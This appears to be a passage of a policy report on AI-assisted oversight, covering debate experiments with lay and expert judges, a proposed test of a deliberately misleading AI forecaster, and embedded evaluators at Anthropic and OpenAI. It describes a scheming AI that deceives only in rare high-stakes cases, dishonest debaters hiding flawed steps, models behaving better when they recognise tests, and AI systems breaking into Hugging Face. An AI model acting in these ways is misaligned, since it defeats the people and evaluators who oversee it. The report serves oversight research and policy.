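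Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). However, the study used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side spoke first in two and second in the other two. The gap may exist because the first two were easier.

### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

An AI can also help a judge by finding sources, suggesting answers or pointing out errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the AI sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

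Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared several kinds of help for lay people checking facts in AI-written sentences. They focused on the 280 sentences their fact-checking AI was least confident about. The AI judged 60% of these correctly, and people without help judged 69% correctly. Search results and quotations chosen by the AI raised people's accuracy to 73%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so they did no better overall. Showing them opposing arguments from two AIs neither helped nor hurt their accuracy.

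The best results came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and having several people with access to its evidence vote on the rest. This approach was right on 91.3% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had less success with tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three lay people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

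The researchers then gave people three possible answers from the AI, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, where it most needed correcting, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans (81.2%, down from 89.7%). The researchers did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

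People can find it hard to reject an AI's answers even when they know it makes mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

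### Comparing lay people with experts

None of these studies tested whether lay people or experts gain more from AI help.

| Study | Judges | Did help make them more accurate? | Did it ever make them worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Trained lay people | Yes, especially debate | Not on average |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lay people with opposing views | Debate helped both groups equally | Yes, a consultant harmed those who accepted the consensus |
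| Carro and colleagues | Lay people | Debate did | No clear harm |
| Liu and colleagues | Lay people | Not tested | Tricks helped whichever side used them |
| Jain and colleagues | Lay people, some with practice | Evidence did, at first | Yes, AI verdicts harmed practised raters |
| Shi and colleagues | Lay people | Only on some tasks | Yes, they caught fewer of the AI's errors |
| Recchia and colleagues | Lay people | Not overall | They grew more confident in some wrong answers |

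The closest thing to a comparison of lay and expert judges comes from Jain and colleagues, who returned to the same pool of raters after many had gained experience. The raters' average accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer made a clear difference, and its full output, including a verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate. Help designed for beginners may be wrong for experts, though practised fact-checkers are far less specialised than virologists or security engineers.

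Real experts may make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that professional forecasters valued an algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. It also cites a finding that experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to misdiagnose patients.

Experts seem able to recognise useful criticism from an AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI for checking a paper's code and finding discrepancies, although one thought it beat the human reviewers only in this respect. The scientists were assessing the reviews, so their opinions don't establish whether the AI made them better judges of the papers.

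Some oversight experiments already involve both lay people and experts. In the "sandwiching" design that *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes, a non-expert uses some form of help to supervise a model, and an expert then assesses the result. This measures how close the non-expert comes to the expert's standard, but not how much the same help would have improved the expert's own judgement.

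A trial could answer that by asking, for example, 400 lay people and 400 security engineers to judge the same reports on AI safety tests. Researchers would plant a fault in half of the reports. Within each group, they would randomly assign people to get no help, the relevant evidence, a single AI adviser or a debate. They should report results separately for cases in which the AI was wrong.

Suppose debate raised lay people's accuracy from 55% to 70% and engineers' from 80% to 85%. Lay people would gain three times as much, but an engineer without AI would still be a better judge than a lay person with it. A regulator choosing who should be in charge of checking would pick the engineer, but a local newspaper that couldn't hire one would still benefit a lot from the debate.

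### A deliberately misleading adviser

In most of these experiments, the AI argued for an assigned answer or made honest mistakes. In an article for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden proposes a tougher test. A team would make an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as possible, people would use its advice to forecast events up to a year ahead, and researchers would check whether they noticed they were being misled.

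If people ended up with terrible forecasts, Finnveden thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead us about the coming year and the more distant future. It could probably also mislead us about the next few days in a rare, high-stakes situation that it could recognise. An AI could forecast hundreds of ordinary events accurately and mislead its users only when a great deal depended on the answer, and its good record would make the deception more effective.

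The biased assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting study was a mild version of this, because the researchers had told it to be overconfident but not to deceive anyone. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. For some participants, the AI argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. The researchers allowed it to make things up, and told participants only that it might not always be correct.

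Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation became more careful. By the end, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not learn to tell the two apart, and the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, versus 38% for the always-right one.

Feedback was not enough when people were unsure of their own answer. In one experiment, the AI gave four wrong answers in a row, each followed by a correction, and still persuaded participants 61% of the time on a final question they felt unsure about. They realised that the AI was often wrong but could not tell why, and thought honest error about as likely as deliberate deception. The difference matters to a minister, who might keep using a careless adviser for minor questions but should stop using a dishonest one.

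These participants were psychology students, so the results don't show how well specialists would resist. The AI was also wrong every time, which is easier to detect than a single lie after a long run of good advice. Finnveden's test would be harder to pass in that respect. Failing it would be good evidence that people should not rely on such advice alone, but passing it would show only that one team with one model didn't fool them.

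A minister who uses AI forecasts should record each one and compare it with what happened. Advice on long-term strategy is rarely checked this way, so a misleading adviser would be least likely to be caught there.

### What lay judges could do, and where they may need experts

If debate reliably worked for lay people, it would remove one of the main obstacles to the broad strategy, because voters and journalists could assess claims about AI without years of training. It would also be cheap, because everyone could read the same debate. In the case of the company that wants a permit for its AI project, one AI could argue that the safety tests were sound and another that they were not, and a newspaper could publish the exchange with links to the evidence. Lay readers could probably judge whether the tests had covered a particular danger, or whether a quotation left out an important qualification.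 But many voters would not read as carefully as the participants in these studies, most of whom were paid, and whom Liu and colleagues even required to spend a minimum time on each argument in their study.

Lay judges may be unable to settle hard technical questions even if they read every word. Suppose the AI defending the tests presents a 500-step argument with one false step. Its opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. The judge then sees a detailed case on one side and a vague objection on the other. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and UK AISI describes it as a way for a dishonest AI to stop an honest one from efficiently pointing out its errors. According to its alignment team's research agenda, honesty can in theory be far harder than deception in some debates. The institute still considers debate one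 of the most promising methods.

An expert has a better chance in such a case. An engineer might know from experience that step 212 is the kind that often fails, or that the conclusion contradicts an earlier test. Prior knowledge also seems to have helped in a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data, they found signs that participants did well partly by giving their own answer when they already knew it and trusting the AI when they did not. This works only while people know things that the AI does not, and experts should keep that advantage longer than lay people.

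Experts will also run into questions that none of them can answer alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using their partial knowledge. A heart specialist who cannot name a patient's illness may still be able to rule out heart disease. With enough of these judgements, researchers can estimate how often an AI's diagnoses are right without anyone knowing the full answer to each case. A regulator could try the same with an AI that diagnoses why safety tests failed, by asking security engineers, biologists and statisticians to rule out the explanations they know to be wrong.

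## Outside evaluators, legislators and the public

A security engineer can rule out an explanation for a failed safety test only if the company shares the test with them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show small teams of outside evaluators more than the public can see, and six companies set a deadline for hiring auditors. These arrangements apply the concentrated strategy to oversight, because a few experts examine a company and everyone else relies on their reports. Voters, legislators, courts and the press can also embarrass a company or change the law, but they cannot look inside a model. So far, the experts have found things that people without that access could not have known, and the companies have decided how much of the evidence to make public.

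### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do serious harm while a company's own staff are using it, long before its release. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model reveals little about them. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

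Apollo's main example is an attack in which OpenAI's AI systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about timing doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

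Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

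Three weeks later, METR published its first major findings from inside the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October, mostly before the announcement of wider access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

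METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and different ways of analysing the test scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Its rough guess was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

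The evaluators could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, the company's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

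In the spring, METR (2026) had found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, and it expected Anthropic to change the public version. Finding such a fault is a best-shot task, since one careful team with access to unpublished material was enough to do it.

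### What the public could not read

METR's November assessment lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and point out where a missing passage mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

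Evaluators have not always had to leave out so much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. With a few exceptions, which the report identifies, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because the earlier exercise was about whether AI systems inside the companies might misbehave, whereas the later one was about how quickly a company was improving its models, which competitors would be eager to know. If so, the public may get the least evidence about the speed of AI progress, one of the things it most needs to know to decide how urgently to act.

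### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

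| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on talking to staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Only the selected run, within agreed access |
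| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, and no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information or delay publication. Transluce, the nonprofit doing the assessment, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is especially restrictive because harm before release is one of the main reasons to work inside the company. But its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's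 board, which is independent of the company's management, and it can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Limits on talking to employees are another problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

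Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is better than saying nothing, but readers would not learn that the monitoring had stopped.

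Transluce's pilot was not due to begin until early December, and Apollo's will last into 2027. So the agreements show what OpenAI was willing to permit, but not yet whether the assessors can find a serious problem and tell the public about it.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for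 its safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

The accord's commitments are voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the audits. It extends outside review to companies that have not announced anything like METR's access at Anthropic, but each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, though Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

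Even an honest auditor would have trouble judging whether an AI system is safe. Financial auditors can mostly rely on established rules when they check a company's books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no equivalent, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass such tests. Cotra concludes that companies should publish the evidence itself, since the field cannot develop good standards if everyone has to rely on a few people's private judgement.

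Companies have legitimate secrets, and Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious people. But that risk is a better reason to withhold the details of a dangerous ability than to withhold figures on how fast a company's research is going. Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information could help its competitors.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve its interests. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal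 ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's record is partial evidence against Gyges's argument. METR took no payment from Anthropic, criticised one of its risk reports, and publicly contradicted the impression another report gave about the speed of research. Gyges wrote before METR's November assessment, which is hard to read as a favour to Anthropic. But Anthropic broadly agreed with that assessment, and METR judged the immediate risk to be low. A harder test would come if METR found a fault that required Anthropic to abandon its most valuable model, because the company would then have much more reason to deny requests or choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

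The objection that evaluators lack authority is even stronger. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR can tell the public that Anthropic withheld something, but it cannot make the company hand it over or stop a training run.

Money could also weaken evaluators' independence as the field grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That would ease the staff shortage. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may be more reluctant than a nonprofit to offend a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. One solution would be for every developer to pay into a common fund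 and for a public body to assign the evaluators.

### What legislators and the public can demand

Public worry may already have had some effect. NPR places Altman's September promise in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when fears of catastrophe had caught the public's attention. But Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, so it is hard to tell the effect of public worry from that of competition. The public also had no influence over the terms, which turned out narrower than the promise. The episode suggests that an alarmed public can get a company to make a commitment, which is a much smaller achievement than an informed public getting a rule changed.

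The press then helped people see the difference by comparing Altman's words with the published agreements, which required no access to a model. Reporters could do this because the evaluators had insisted on the right to describe their working conditions, which they could do without revealing OpenAI's trade secrets.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about METR's assessment and requested the full version. White (2026), head of the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive. In the letter, White accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

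Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Even if Anthropic agreed, the committee's members could not tell voters what they had read, just as the Maltese MP could not have disclosed the contents of the OpenAI contract. They would also need help to understand the material, but they could at least find out whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions.

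The exchange shows how the two routes depend on each other. The committee would hardly have known what to ask for without METR, but METR could only report that Anthropic had removed the evidence unless a legislature or regulator backed it. The committee has so far only made requests, so neither body has been able to make the company disclose anything.

The same dependence would limit a citizens' assembly on AI. The Fort Collins residents could question experts about everything relevant to the stadium site. Members of an assembly on AI could question METR's staff, but the staff could not show them the redacted evidence. If researchers recorded the members' opinions before and after, a change might only mean that the members trusted METR.

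A law could require more than the companies now volunteer. White's letter mentions that Amodei has proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. To enforce such a limit, an official would have to be able to measure that speed. If the limit were twice the old rate, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would not settle whether Anthropic had broken it. A regulator would need continuous access to internal data and agreement on how to measure progress, and evaluators can help with the measurement. It would also need a legislature to give it the power to order a delay while it checked.

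### What AI assistance could add

AI would help each group with a different part of the work, but in most cases the benefit has been argued for and not yet demonstrated.

| Group | What AI could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Analyse internal data and search long records for misbehaviour | METR used AI for data analysis at Anthropic, but did not measure how much it improved the results |
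| Legislators | Explain technical reports and suggest questions | In some experiments, debates between AIs helped lay people judge claims, but the judges were not legislators |
| Journalists | Compare a company's promises with its later actions | Plausible, but reporters did this for OpenAI's agreements without needing advanced tools |
| Voters | Explain the dispute and trace claims to their sources | Chatbots can teach political facts, with no clear advantage over web search |

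Evaluators' strongest tools often come from the company they are examining. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used most of this for data analysis. If a Claude model tended to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, it might also miss it when searching another Claude model's records. Evaluators could repeat part of the search with a competitor's model, but Anthropic is unlikely to let them send confidential data to OpenAI. An open-weight model running on Anthropic's computers would avoid that problem, though it would probably be less capable. Transluce's agreement lets it bring some of its own tools, which should also help.

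For everyone else, missing evidence is a bigger obstacle than a lack of help in understanding the evidence they have. An excellent assistant could explain to Byrne's committee why METR's estimate ranges so widely and list the data that would narrow it. But it could not recover what Anthropic removed, and neither could assistants given to every voter.

More disclosure would therefore make AI assistance more useful. If a company had to publish the questions and results of its safety tests, thousands of people could use different models to look for faults, and an expert would need to check only the most promising findings. A regulator would need enough engineers to review these findings without building up a backlog like the one for software flaws.

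### Slow and misinformed publics

People usually object that the public acts too slowly to be relied on. METR began its assessment on 12 August, and 16 weeks later Anthropic refused to give Byrne the full version. If METR is right about the pace, the company made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would once have made in about 32. A new law would take far longer, and a court case often begins only after someone has been harmed.

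But legislators can decide in advance who may inspect a company, what it must hand over and who can order it to wait, so they don't have to vote on every model. Inspectors could then act within days. Expert oversight can be slow too. The accord, for example, sets no date for completing audits.

People may also misunderstand what the experts find. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it is a poor measure of how fast the company's models improve, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for computing power. A newspaper that wanted to alarm its readers could print the 12, while a lobbyist could quote the lowest estimate in the same assessment, 1.1. A claim-tracing tool could help by showing readers what each number measures and what METR thought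 of it.

Voters can make a sensible demand without knowing which estimate is right. When a company seeks a permit for a project in which AI would do most of the research, voters can insist that the regulator's engineers see the full evidence first. The engineers might conclude that the chance of a serious accident is 2%. Parliament would still have to decide the questions that go beyond engineering, including whether that risk is acceptable and who should bear it.
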